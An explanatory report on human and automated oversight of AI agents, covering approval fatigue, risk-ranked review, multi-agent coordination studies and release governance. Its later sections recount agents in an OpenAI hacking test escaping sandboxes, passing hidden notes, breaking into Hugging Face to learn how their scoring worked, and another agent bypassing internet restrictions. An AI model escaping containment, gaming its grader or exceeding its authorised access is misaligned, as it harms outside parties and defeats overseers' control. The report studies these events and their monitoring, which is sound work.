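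Claude Code users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude proposed, compared with 3% of individual actions. Reviewing a plan means checking it against what the user wants, and she is a better judge of that than the agent, but reviewing a command often means predicting what a line of code will do.

Many users respond to constant prompts by turning them off. Anthropic reports that 25% of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, users had approved actions automatically, and in 31, the prompt didn't make the effect of the action clear. For example, a request to run a script called "setup.py" looks routine whatever the script does.

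For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. How closely people checked an agent depended on trust, time pressure, the importance of the task and the consequences of the action. The researchers warn that repeated approval may reflect fatigue, so software that learns from past approvals shouldn't treat it as a lasting preference.

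Enforcing limits on what an AI system can access can reduce the number of approval prompts. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) reports that a sandbox cut prompts by 84% in internal use, because Claude could work with approved files and internet addresses without asking. With fewer prompts, a developer would have more time for each.

Users also change how they oversee an agent as they gain experience. The Decoder, reporting on an Anthropic study, says new users let Claude Code run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions. Anthropic says experienced users approve automatically about twice as often but also interrupt the agent more. They seem to watch the work and step in when it goes wrong instead of judging each step. This takes less effort, but users have to notice problems in time, which Anthropic expects to get harder as agents write more complicated commands and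 work in groups.

### Reviewing 100 actions instead of 1,000

An organisation can also be more selective about what its reviewers check. Suppose a company's agents take 1,000 actions a day, of which 10 are harmful, and each review takes 30 seconds. The company can review everything, or have software rank the actions by risk and review only the top 100.

| | Review all 1,000 | Review the riskiest 100 |
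|---|---|---|
| Harmful actions among those reviewed | 10 | 8 |
| Reviewing time | 8.3 hours | 50 minutes |
| Share of the reviewed harmful actions caught | 60% | 80% |
| Harmful actions stopped | 6 | 6.4 |

The selective approach stops slightly more harm in a tenth of the time, but only if the ranking is good and reviewers pay more attention when they have less to read. If reviewers still caught only 60% of the harmful actions they saw, they would stop 4.8. They need to catch at least 75% to match a full review. If the 100 actions ranked riskiest included only five of the harmful ones, an 80% catch rate would stop only four. A random selection of 100 actions would include one harmful action on average.

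Both catch rates may be too high. Suppose one reviewer caught 17% of harmful actions in her first 50 reviews and 5% after that, roughly as Anthropic's testers did. If the harmful actions were evenly spread, she would stop about 0.6 a day by reviewing everything and 0.9 by reviewing the riskiest 100. The ranking would still help, but most harmful actions would get through either way.

The example also treats all harmful actions as equally bad. If one of the two the ranking missed would do more harm than the other nine together, reviewing everything could be worthwhile. An attacker would also try to make a harmful action look routine, like the report for the auditor. To check the ranking, the company could review 45 of the other 900 actions at random each day, which would take about 23 minutes. It would find a harmful one about once every ten days, so it would need months to learn how many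 the ranking was missing.

### Debugging, appeal and audit

People who favour explanations can reply that these experiments test only one use of them. A developer may want an explanation to find a fault, a customer may want one to challenge a decision, and an auditor may need one to find out, months later, what happened. The experiments don't measure these benefits because they only score whether participants accepted correct outputs and rejected incorrect ones.

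The evidence for debugging includes the pneumonia model, in which researchers found and corrected the misleading asthma pattern, and the New York electrical grid project, in which readable results exposed data errors. Both examples involve models that people could read directly, so they support interpretable models more than explanations added afterwards. Added explanations can also mislead developers. Bansal and colleagues cite research in which explanations led data scientists to trust models too much when deciding whether to deploy them.

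An explanation needs to be specific and true to be useful in an appeal. A customer who is told that her refund request came too late can send a receipt with a later date, but the receipt won't help if the shop refused her for another reason. The shop could measure how much explanations help by giving reasons to some refused customers and not to others, then comparing how many wrong refusals each group gets reversed.

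Auditing an agent requires a record that doesn't depend on the agent's own account. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian propose that each time an agent pauses, the system should record what was missing, what the agent did about it and the result. But even an accurate log can be uninformative. Anthropic notes that if hidden instructions trick an agent into sending out private data, the log shows only a successful, authorised request. The auditor would also need to know what the agent had read beforehand and where the data came from. Hossain and colleagues' monitor is designed to record this.

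## Running many agents together

A person who struggles to review one agent's actions will have more trouble with ten, so developers often have another agent assign the work and check the results. If this works, control lets an organisation run more agents than it could otherwise manage, as the enabling view predicts. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, a paper by Kim, Gu and colleagues at Google and MIT (2025, later revised and extended), reports the largest test so far.

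### Five arrangements and one mistake

Kim and colleagues compared five ways to organise the work. Suppose the agents are writing a report on a company, and one misreads the company's revenue as $40 million instead of $400 million.

- *One agent* does everything. The wrong figure affects all its later work, but the agent may notice when another document contradicts it.
- *Independent agents* work without contact, and a final step combines their answers. That step sees only finished answers, so it may copy the wrong figure into the report.
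- *Peer exchange* lets the agents debate in rounds. Another agent may challenge the figure, or may adopt it.
- *A central coordinator* divides the task, gives each worker a part and examines the results before combining them. It can send the figure back. If the coordinator itself makes the mistake, every worker starts from it. According to *InconLens* (2026), this is one of the most widely used arrangements.
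- *A hybrid* adds some direct messages between workers. They may correct the figure sooner, or spread it before the coordinator sees it.

Contact between agents can help or harm. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) reports that groups of agents filter out unrelated errors well, but that an error can grow into a false consensus when agents keep reusing each other's text. Agents can pass on a bad plan in the same way, as several hundred did in the July 2026 attack on the company Hugging Face.

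### What 260 configurations showed

Kim and colleagues tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six benchmarks, which gave 260 combinations of model, arrangement and benchmark. The teams usually had three workers. Every arrangement had the same tools and instructions, and an average of 4,800 tokens of reasoning per attempt. Team members had to share that allowance, so the experiment tested whether several agents reasoning briefly do better than one reasoning for longer.

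The table shows average success rates for four of the arrangements. Some are calculated from the percentage changes that the researchers report.

| | One agent | Independent | Peer exchange | Coordinator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web research (BrowseComp-Plus) | 32% | 21% | 35% | 32% |
| Command-line tasks (Terminal-Bench) | 34% | 35% | 32% | 28% |
| Financial analysis (Finance Agent) | 35% | 55% | 61% | 63% |
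| Software repair (SWE-bench Verified) | 52% | 44% | 49% | 51% |
| Planning in Minecraft (PlanCraft) | 57% | 17% | 33% | 28% |
| Office tasks (Workbench) | 63% | 56% | 66% | 62% |

The best and worst results are often quoted as +80.8% and −70.0%, which are changes relative to one agent's score. With a coordinator, success in financial analysis rose from 34.9% to 63.1%, a gain of 28 percentage points. With independent agents, success in planning fell from 56.8% to 17.0%.

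Financial analysis is easy to split among agents because one can read the news while another reads company filings and a third looks at operations. In the planning tasks, each crafted item changes the materials available for the next step, so an agent can't plan its part without knowing exactly what the others have done.

*Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (Banu, 2026) gives a simple calculation of how many tokens such handovers add. Suppose fixing a bug takes three steps of 100 tokens each. One agent needs 300 tokens. If three agents take a step each, there are two handovers, and each might need 25 tokens to write and read a message and another 20 to work out what it omitted. The total is 390 tokens, and the extra 90 bring no benefit unless one of the agents has knowledge or abilities the others lack.

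Averaged over all six benchmarks, a single agent succeeded 46.6% of the time, peers 47.7%, coordinated teams 46.3%, hybrids 45.2% and independent agents 37.0%. But a single agent took 7.2 turns per task, while a coordinated team took 27.7 and a hybrid 44.3. Coordinated teams also had about a third as many successes per token as a single agent. With similar success rates, they must have used about three times as many tokens in total. The token matching therefore can't have covered all the tokens used, and the extra tokens would, if anything, have favoured the teams.

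Larger teams cost disproportionately more. The researchers fitted this formula to the average number of turns T for n agents:

T = 2.72 × (n + 0.5)^1.724

It predicts about 69 turns for six agents and 157 for ten, but these figures are extrapolated from small teams. The number of turns also depends on how the agents are arranged, since three independent agents took less than half as many turns as three that debated.

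### The 45% rule

Adding agents tended to lower performance once a single agent succeeded on more than about 45% of tasks. One possible reason is that a strong agent leaves few failures for a team to fix, while coordination still adds overhead.

The threshold comes from a regression, a formula that predicts success from several quantities at once. In it, the effect of adding agents is proportional to

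0.040 − 0.236 × b

where b is how far the single agent's score lies above the average, in standard deviations. The effect is zero when b is 0.17, which corresponds to a success rate of about 45%.

The data don't locate this threshold precisely. The 95% confidence interval for the 0.040 estimate runs from −0.074 to 0.155. Even if the 0.236 estimate were exact, the threshold could lie anywhere from 0.31 standard deviations below the average score to 0.66 above it. When the researchers accounted for the similarity of results from the same benchmark, the 0.236 was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.105). They call this saturation effect their most robust finding, but the p-value they quote for it, 0.004, is for a different term in the regression, which shows only that systems do better where a single agent already does well.

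Kim and colleagues also checked the rule on SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench, where it correctly predicted whether the best team would beat one agent in 15 of 16 cases. Each case used only 20 tasks, so a typical score could be wrong by about 20 points either way. Luck can also produce the pattern the rule predicts, because a team will look good beside a single agent that happens to score too low and bad beside one that happens to score too high.

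The benchmark averages fit the rule only loosely. Adding a coordinator made results worse on Terminal-Bench, even though a single agent scored below 45%, while peer exchange helped slightly on Workbench, where a single agent scored well above 45%. Whether the task divides into separate parts seems to matter more than whether a single agent scores above 45%.

### What "17.2 times" means

Kim and colleagues report that independent agents amplified errors by a factor of 17.2, compared with 7.8 for peers, 5.1 for hybrids and 4.4 for coordinated teams. These figures do not necessarily mean that a team without control fails 17 times as often as a single agent, or that a coordinator removes most of the danger.

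The 17.2 figure comes from the record of what agents wrote and did while working, and many errors in that record may never affect the result. It cannot be a ratio of task failure rates. A single agent failed on 53.4% of tasks, so a team that failed on every task would fail only 1.87 times as often. Independent agents failed 1.18 times as often as a single agent, and coordinated teams failed almost exactly as often as a single agent.

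On the study's other measures of error, teams whose members checked each other's work, through a coordinator or in debate, made 22.7% fewer factual errors than a single agent, although the trace-level figures show such teams making several times more errors. Coordinated teams also forgot or omitted earlier information in 8.3% of cases, compared with 15.8% to 25.2% for single agents. Members of hybrid teams misread messages or got in each other's way in 12.4% of cases, compared with 1.8% in teams with a coordinator alone.

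Error amplification did little to explain which systems succeeded. In the regression, its own effect was indistinguishable from zero (p = 0.658), and so was its interaction with the number of tools. There was some sign that it mattered more where single agents were strong (p = 0.022). The test was weak, though, because the researchers used the same amplification value for each arrangement on every benchmark. With so few distinct values, the regression could hardly separate the effect of error amplification from the effects of other differences between arrangements.

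The full regression had a cross-validated R² of 0.373, meaning it explained about 37% of the variation in success among configurations it had not been fitted to. A version that used only the model's general ability, the number of tools and the number of agents had an R² of 0.360. Adding the single agent's score and all the measurements of coordination, errors and overhead therefore increased the explained variation by about one percentage point.

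Kim and colleagues emphasise a more practical test, in which the regression correctly predicted the best arrangement for 87% of held-out configurations. For three newer models doing web research, it predicted that the hybrid would be best for all three, but the hybrid was best for none.

If an organisation has already decided to run several agents, it should have some way of comparing their work, since independent agents did much worse than the rest. This doesn't require a central controller, because peers did slightly better on average than coordinated teams. Outside financial analysis, the coordinator mostly brought the team back to roughly what one agent could do alone, or left it worse. The results therefore don't support the broader claim that control makes agents scale.

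### How much a checking hub can help

Banu's paper includes a simple model of why a central check should help. Suppose n workers each do a separate part of a job, each part is wrong with probability p, and one wrong part ruins the result. Without a check, the job fails with probability

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

This is never more than np. Now suppose a hub sees every part and catches a share d of the errors. An error survives with probability p(1 − d), so the job fails with probability

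1 − (1 − p(1 − d))ⁿ

which is never more than np(1 − d). Banu divides both limits by p, so that the job fails at most n times as often as a single worker without the hub, and at most n(1 − d) times as often with it. If each part is wrong 10% of the time, the chance that the job fails is:

| Share of errors the hub catches | 3 workers | 10 workers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.1% | 65.1% |
| 50% | 14.3% | 40.1% |
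| 90% | 3.0% | 9.6% |

A hub that catches half the errors helps a team of three workers, but a team of ten still fails on two jobs in five. The hub has to catch a larger share of errors as the team grows, though in practice it may catch a smaller share because it has more to read.

A single agent that did all three parts and got each wrong 10% of the time would also fail on 27.1% of jobs, and the same hub would help it just as much. The model therefore doesn't show that dividing work causes errors. The hub's benefit comes from checking, as with the checker on the 50-step task, and has little to do with the number of agents.

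The calculation assumes that the workers' errors are independent and that the hub catches the same share of them in every part. It also leaves out false alarms and checking time. Independence is the most doubtful assumption. If all the workers use one model and read the same misleading document, they may make the same mistake, and a hub built on that model may fail to catch it.

In another part of the paper, Banu works out what happens when a checker tends to miss the errors that a worker tends to make. Suppose the worker is wrong 10% of the time and the checker misses 10% of errors. If the two are unrelated, a wrong result gets through 1% of the time. In general, when both rates equal p and the correlation between them is ρ, the rate is

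p²(1 − ρ) + ρp

With a correlation of 0.5, a wrong result gets through 5.5% of the time, so the checker cuts errors by less than half instead of by nine tenths. Banu cites an old experiment by Knight and Leveson in which programmers separately wrote versions of the same program, and the versions failed on the same inputs much more often than they would have by chance. A different kind of check, such as running the code or comparing a total with the ledger, is less likely to share the worker's mistakes.

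Banu warns against putting the figures from Kim and colleagues into this model, even though the figures and the model agree in direction. The model's limit for three workers without a hub is 3, so Kim and colleagues' figure of 17.2 must measure something else.

### Tests since then

*Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (Yang and Shi, 2026), a study of customer service, is the most direct challenge to the 45% rule. Yang and Shi used the airline, retail and telecom tasks in τ²-bench and published their plan before running the experiment. They compared a single agent with a team of three built from the same model, over about 7,950 simulated conversations. In the team, a coordinator talked to the customer, a second agent read and changed the database, and a third gave advice on company policy.

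The team did worse than the single agent in 12 of the 13 valid combinations of model and subject, and tied in the other. Its success rate was 28 percentage points lower on average (95% interval 12 to 44). In the two cases where the 45% rule predicted a benefit, the team did worse by 13 and 22 points. The researchers limited how much text each team could generate, based on how much the single agent used. Without this limit, the team at best matched the single agent, while using 5.5 times as many tokens.

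The team also did not measurably reduce wrongful changes to the database, the failure that a coordinator and a policy adviser should help most to prevent. Conversations that had failed in other ways now ran out of budget or ended with nothing done.

But this team had a serious flaw. The coordinator planned without seeing the descriptions of the tools, and the database agent carried out only about a quarter of the coordinator's orders for changes exactly as written. Yang and Shi had prepared a corrected version but did not run the full experiment with it. The policy adviser also could not block actions, and they did not test a version that could. Their results are good evidence against adding a coordinator of this kind, but much weaker evidence about a check with the power to stop an action. The results also depended on the simulated customer. With the benchmark's usual simulator, the team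 gained 10 points in the case nearest to 45%.

*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes this as a general problem. Most comparisons change both what each agent can see and how the agents are organised, so nobody can tell which change made the difference.

Other comparisons that Yang and Shi review mostly favour single agents once computing is equal. Tran and Kiela (2026) found that one agent was best or tied for best at every budget except the smallest. Jwalapuram and colleagues (2026) found that automatically designed teams mostly did worse than drawing five answers from one model and taking the most common, even though the teams cost up to ten times as much. But Kang and colleagues (2026) found that adding a verifier to check an agent's actions against the conversation raised the share of airline tasks completed in all four attempts by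 6 to 12 points. They did not equalise computing, so part of the gain may come from the extra computing.

Teams of agents succeed more clearly in programming. *WybeCoder* (2026) describes a system that writes code along with proofs that the code is correct, splitting each proof into smaller goals for different agents. With GPT-5, giving one team more computing worked better than starting a second copy of the team until the budget reached about 1,200 calls to the model. For agents working in sequence, starting a second copy became better after about 22 calls. Like financial analysis, this work divides into parts, and software can check a proof without relying on another agent's opinion.

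### Choosing an arrangement

It is sensible to start with one agent, which is the best choice when each step depends on the last or when all the work happens within one conversation with a customer. A developer who wants specialists can often give one agent several sets of instructions, called skills, instead. *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail* (2026) reports that this performs nearly as well as a team of agents, with fewer tokens and less delay. It stops working well when the agent has too many skills to choose from, especially if some are easily confused.

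More agents are worth testing when the parts of a job are mostly independent, or when speed matters more than token use. In Banu's example, three reviews of a supplier take eight minutes each. One agent would need 24 minutes, while three working in parallel would finish in ten, including two minutes to hand out the reviews and combine the results. If one agent already succeeds on more than half its tasks, a team of agents will need to show a clear gain over it in a paired test with equal computing.

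A central check makes sense when one bad part can spoil the whole result and the checker can see something the workers can't. The checker should be able to block a result, since advice that workers can ignore may change little. Using a cheaper model in some roles is risky. When Kim and colleagues mixed strong and weak models in coordinated teams, the mixed teams scored 12.6 points lower on average than teams using only the stronger model. The mixed teams did slightly better with the strong model as a worker than as the coordinator.

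Checking results can become the bottleneck. If each worker produces a result every 20 minutes and the coordinator needs two minutes to check one, the coordinator can keep up with ten workers. With 15, it falls behind by 15 results an hour, and the extra five workers add only cost. The clearest sign of this is a growing queue of finished work while the rate of accepted results stays the same.

Other signs appear in the logs. More runs may end because the budget ran out, as they did for Yang and Shi. The coordinator's messages may take up a growing share of the tokens. Workers may also redo tasks because the coordinator's summary left out something they needed.

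A coordinator can also keep the queue short by checking less carefully, which is harder to notice. The developer can plant known errors in the workers' results and measure what share the coordinator catches as the team grows, as Hsu and colleagues suggest doing with human reviewers. If the share falls, the developer can move routine checks into ordinary software, send the coordinator only the riskiest results, or run fewer agents.

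## Reviewing, delaying and pausing releases

Finished work can also pile up just before a release. Many companies won't release a new version of their software until a manager or committee outside the team has approved it. Researchers have studied these approvals for much longer than they have studied reviews of AI systems.

### Approval from outside the team

Much of the research comes from DORA, a programme on software delivery that began in 2015 and later became part of Google. Its founders, Nicole Forsgren, Jez Humble and Gene Kim, reported in the 2018 book *Accelerate* that organisations requiring outside approval took longer to get a change to users, released less often and took longer to restore service after a failure. Outside approval was not correlated with the share of changes that failed. Team Topologies' *When DORA metrics meet governance in banking* quotes the book's conclusion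 that outside approval is "worse than having no change approval process at all". The book recommends having a colleague on the team review each change and using automated tests to catch faulty ones.

Waiting for approval can make failures harder to fix. Suppose a team makes 25 changes a week, each with a 2% chance of containing a fault. If the team releases each change separately, one release in 50 has a fault, and the cause is clear. If the team waits for a weekly committee meeting and releases all 25 changes together, about 40% of releases contain at least one fault, and engineers have to search 25 changes to find the cause.

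But the findings are correlations, and companies probably require outside approval where failures are most likely or most expensive. Suppose 20% of changes to a bank's payment system would fail without outside approval and 15% fail with it. Suppose also that a retailer doesn't require outside approval, and 15% of changes to its website fail. Comparing the two companies would show no difference in failure rates, even though approval prevents a quarter of the bank's failures. The evidence that outside approval slows delivery is more convincing, because waiting for a committee takes time.

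Google DORA's more recent work covers AI coding tools. Its *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025) draws on a global survey from June and July 2025, in which 95% of respondents used AI. It describes AI as an amplifier that makes strong organisations stronger and the problems of struggling ones worse. Harvey (2025) writes in *DORA 2025* that AI increases how much software teams deliver but often makes releases less stable. According to TechTarget, AI use was no longer associated with slower delivery, but it was still associated with instability. Harvey told TechTarget that this was no surprise, because there is always pressure to move faster and stability comes second.

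The survey can't show whether the AI-written changes were worse or whether teams made more changes than they could check. It also came before the more capable coding agents of late 2025 and 2026.

### When code arrives faster than people can review it

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies one software company during this later period. In June 2025, the company's technology chief told engineers to use AI to double their output within a year, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed code change, and merging it adds the change to the program. The company did not take part in the analysis, which covered 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

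| | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly pull requests per active developer | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed with a written comment from a person | 39% | 21% |
| Reviewed by an AI tool | 19% | 84% |
| Merged | 91% | 85% |

Output per developer rose to 2.09 times its earlier level, but AI may not have caused the whole increase. When the researchers compared each developer only with colleagues in the same month, they estimated that output rose by a factor of 1.46. They call the company an unusually favourable case because it did not limit spending on AI tools and had many new projects.

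The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 changed lines, which suggests that developers didn't reach the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. Longer hours explained at most a fifth of the gain. These checks are good evidence that developers were producing more code, but they don't measure how useful it was.

The company's number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its earlier level, while its number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times. If the company had kept the share of work reviewed and the load on each reviewer unchanged, it could have handled only about half as many pull requests as it did. Instead, it gave reviewers more work and relied more on AI review. People reviewed more than twice as many pull requests as before, but the number that no person reviewed rose about ninefold.

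This change did not cause an obvious collapse in quality. The share of pull requests that reverted an earlier change, often because it had broken something, fell slightly. He and colleagues call the merge rate essentially flat, though it fell by six percentage points. The drop could mean that reviewers rejected more work or that developers abandoned more.

The count of reverts can miss a lot, because a security flaw that nobody has found, or code that will be hard to change next year, doesn't cause a revert. The researchers also estimate that reverts per developer rose to 1.4 times their earlier level, which looks like an improvement only because all pull requests rose to 1.8 times theirs. They conclude that quality did not drop suddenly, but that they can't rule out other harms.

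Human review did slow some work. After the company set its target, pull requests labelled as AI-written took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merge than the same author's other pull requests that month, after allowing for size. They received more comments but did not go through more rounds of revision, so the delay may come more from busy reviewers than from bad code. The AI-written changes could also have been more complicated in ways the researchers didn't measure.

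The same pressure may exist at companies that develop AI. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organisations, most of them prominent AI developers. Throughout the period, people reviewed about 80% of pull requests that showed no sign of AI use. The rate was typically about eight percentage points lower for pull requests that did show signs of it. Weighting the results by contributor removed the gap, so a few prolific people may account for it. Among contributors the paper classes as "fleet operators", the review rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%. Part of that drop came from changes in which projects were active, since the rate fell only to 40% in projects active throughout.

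### Surveys of companies that use AI

Surveys of companies that deploy AI seem to support both sides. OneTrust, which sells AI governance software, reports that 96% of its respondents had an AI project that was slowed or complicated. Databricks, whose data platform includes governance tools, links governance to more deployment of AI. Both companies benefit if customers decide they need better governance software.

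The 96% figure shows little about how long the delays were, because it counts a project that needed one extra form the same as one that lost six months. It also doesn't distinguish reviews that delayed sound projects from reviews that stopped dangerous ones.

A link between governance and deployment is just as hard to interpret, because companies with more experience of AI are likely to have more of both. Suppose 100 experienced companies run ten AI systems each, and 80 of these companies have governance tools. Another 100 companies are new to AI and run two systems each, and 20 of these companies have the tools. Companies with the tools then run 8.4 systems on average, while companies without them run 3.6. The tools appear to more than double deployment, although they have no effect in this example.

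Causation could also run the other way, since a company with fifty AI systems has more reason to buy software for keeping track of them. A better test would follow each company before and after it adopted the tools, and compare its change with the change over the same period at companies that hadn't yet adopted them. A study of coding tools by He and colleagues used this method.

The research company Gartner has forecast that companies will cancel many of their AI agents or give them less autonomy. Even if Gartner is right, the cancellations won't show whether governance helps or hinders AI systems. A company might cancel an agent because its controls were too weak or too expensive, or because the agent wasn't useful.

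### The Hugging Face incident

A company that trains the most capable models needs to review them during training and testing as well as before release. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several models could attack software. In the test, called ExploitGym, an agent has to use a flaw in a program to retrieve a hidden piece of data. OpenAI ran the agents in sandboxes and turned off some of the safeguards that its customers' agents have, to find out the most the models could do.

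Agents escaped from the sandboxes, worked together and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's own accounts show that its staff had seen warning signs for weeks. The table combines the timeline in OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) with details from the technical report OpenAI published the same day.

| Date | What agents did | What staff did |
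|---|---|---|
| 12–13 May | Left notes for each other in a shared software service | |
| 26 May | Used the service to reach the internet | Around this time, one team noticed the notes and the internet access |
| 26–27 June | Gained administrator access to the service | Investigated an alert, traced the activity to ExploitGym and advised that stopping the test was not required |
| 4–7 July | Overloaded the service until it failed | Took it offline, removed passwords, blocked known weaknesses and resumed testing |
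| 8 July | Found new ways to leave notes and reach the internet | |
| 11–13 July | Broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems | |
| 19–20 July | Gained administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster | Investigated an alert, connected the activity to Hugging Face and began containing it |

Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion on 16 July, three days before OpenAI's alert. OpenAI says the incident did not affect its customers' data.

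OpenAI let three outside researchers from METR and Redwood Research, which study the risks of advanced AI, examine part of what happened. They report in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents used the shared notes as a message board. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack.

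The test's designers had unintentionally given many of these agents impossible tasks. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board were among those 198. The agents had quickly worked out how to produce the hidden data without solving the task. But they believed the scoring software would check how they had obtained it, so they attacked Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the scoring worked. OpenAI had not included that check, so the attack did not improve their scores. The agents were pursuing a proxy so persistently that they broke into another company's systems.

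METR's account is independent, but its scope was narrow. METR took no payment except free use of OpenAI's models, for which it used about $400,000 worth of credits, though OpenAI could remove confidential details. OpenAI also chose the dates, from 26 June to 13 July, and the researchers concentrated on the last week. METR did not examine the earlier events in May or how OpenAI responded, so most of what outsiders know about the warnings OpenAI missed comes from OpenAI itself.

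### Whether existing safeguards would have stopped it

OpenAI already had software that monitored agents' reasoning and actions, but didn't run it on these tests. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before agents broke into Hugging Face. It also built a test of how often models attack surrounding systems during ExploitGym, and found that the instructions and software it uses for ChatGPT can make these attacks more than 100 times rarer.

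This supports the enabling view, since controls that OpenAI already used elsewhere might have prevented the incident. But the company says it used the investigation to make its monitor better at recognising this kind of behaviour. A monitor will naturally do well on an incident its developers have just studied, so a fairer test would run the early July version on the July records.

An alert also helps only if someone acts on it. Staff received one on 27 June and correctly traced the activity to the test, but the test continued. Under OpenAI's new rules, when monitoring raises one of its most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This is stricter than asking someone to judge whether stopping seems necessary, because staff must now pause if they are still unsure.

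OpenAI had a legitimate reason to run the tests without its full safeguards, because a filter that makes a model refuse to attack software would hide how well the model can do it. A monitor would not change the result unless it detected something serious enough to stop. OpenAI could therefore have kept more oversight without making the test much less informative, although monitoring would have used more computing power.

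### What the response delayed

OpenAI first stopped its most capable models from running code or using tools with internet access in its research clusters. It then reviewed each kind of work separately before letting it resume. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, says OpenAI had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold. The company restarted that run on 28 August, but on 1 September it was still holding back some smaller experiments.

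OpenAI says the new security requirements caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", but gives no total. Experts told Fortune that the computing for the investigation alone probably cost between $4 million and $15 million (*OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, 2026). That estimate excludes the delayed research, the staff who moved to security work and whatever the attack cost Hugging Face.

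Some of the cost will continue. OpenAI estimates that monitoring a model takes roughly 20% as much computing as running it, so monitoring a test that used $100,000 of computing would cost about another $20,000. The share may fall, as it did for Anthropic's classifiers, but their task is easier because it doesn't involve investigating long sequences of an agent's actions.

The incident was only one reason for the delays. On 7 August, OpenAI said it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra had reached its safety framework's "Critical" level for hacking ability. The framework required stronger safeguards for such a model, so OpenAI would have had to slow parts of Astra's development even if no agent had attacked Hugging Face. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that Astra was not involved in the attack.

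By 1 September, OpenAI had concluded that Astra did reach the Critical level. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) says the company had delayed parts of the model's development and release over several weeks while it strengthened and tested protections. OpenAI began releasing Astra on 3 September, but at first only a small group of testers could use its most advanced hacking abilities. Customers using the general version got most of Astra's benefits weeks late, and security researchers outside the test group had to wait longer for the hacking abilities they wanted.

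In one test of Astra, OpenAI used ExploitGym's hardest tasks and included tempting targets in the surrounding systems. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to reach those targets 56% of the time, and Astra never did. Astra also refused 91.5% of requests designed to get around its rules on hacking, compared with 59% for Sol.

These improvements can't all be credited to the delay. OpenAI says Astra's better behaviour came from several long-running projects, some of which changed how it trained the model from the start. OpenAI doesn't compare Astra before and after the pause, though that comparison would be the most useful evidence. Astra's reasoning is also harder to monitor than Sol's, so part of the protection OpenAI was adding may work less well on Astra.

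OpenAI warns that the safeguards may also sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, including long tasks with no direct connection to security. In ChatGPT, a user may be able to review the action and continue, but the task stops if it is running through the API that other companies build on. OpenAI doesn't say how often these interruptions happen.

### Later pauses and Anthropic's pledge

OpenAI stopped work again in September. According to Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), an agent in a training run got past internet restrictions on 20 September and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI caught the escape and stopped the run, then paused other training, testing and use of tools for its most capable models. It had restarted its largest run less than a month earlier, so the August safeguards were not enough to prevent another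 escape.

OpenAI also shelved its planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) says the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. The review before release seems to have found a fault that could have harmed customers. But nobody outside the company can tell how often the fault would have mattered in ordinary use, or how useful the model would have been.

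Anthropic also slowed some of its work. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it said it had halted external tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks. Like OpenAI, it decided for itself when to stop and resume.

Six months earlier, Anthropic had dropped a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that under the new policy, the company would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The argument for this condition is that a pause by one company may do little good if its rivals continue. It could make things worse if the rivals are less careful and the company loses its influence over how the industry develops.

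The opposite argument is that a pledge matters most when a company has a lot to lose by keeping it. A company with a large lead can pause without losing much, and might do so without a pledge. Companies in a close race have the strongest reason to keep going, and each can use the others as its excuse. If each would pause provided the others did, a shared rule could let them all pause without any falling behind.

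The August pauses show that companies sometimes stop despite competitive pressure. In Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), the former OpenAI board member Helen Toner calls OpenAI's pause a positive sign. She argues that developers need enough time to meet reasonable safety standards, whether by choice or because they have to, and that no fixed delay would guarantee this. Axios adds that market pressure will partly determine how long such efforts last. All of these pauses were short or partial, so they provide little evidence of whether a company would stop for a year.

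### Delay from review and delay from failure

Some of the delay in 2026 came from a failure that earlier governance might have prevented, so not all of the lost weeks are evidence that governance holds AI back. OpenAI had to investigate the attack and rebuild its systems because agents had already broken out. The extra testing of Astra's hacking abilities, by contrast, was a planned review that OpenAI's own rules required. The published dates don't show how much delay each caused, because OpenAI did both kinds of work in the same weeks and often with the same new safeguards.

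Suppose OpenAI had stopped ExploitGym for two days after the alert on 27 June to find out what the agents were doing. If the stop had prevented an incident that later set training back two weeks, it would have saved 12 days. But a company doesn't know which alerts will lead to incidents, so it would have to stop for other alerts too. If every stop takes two days, every incident sets training back 14 days, and a stop always prevents the incident, stopping saves time overall when more than one alert in seven would otherwise lead to an incident.

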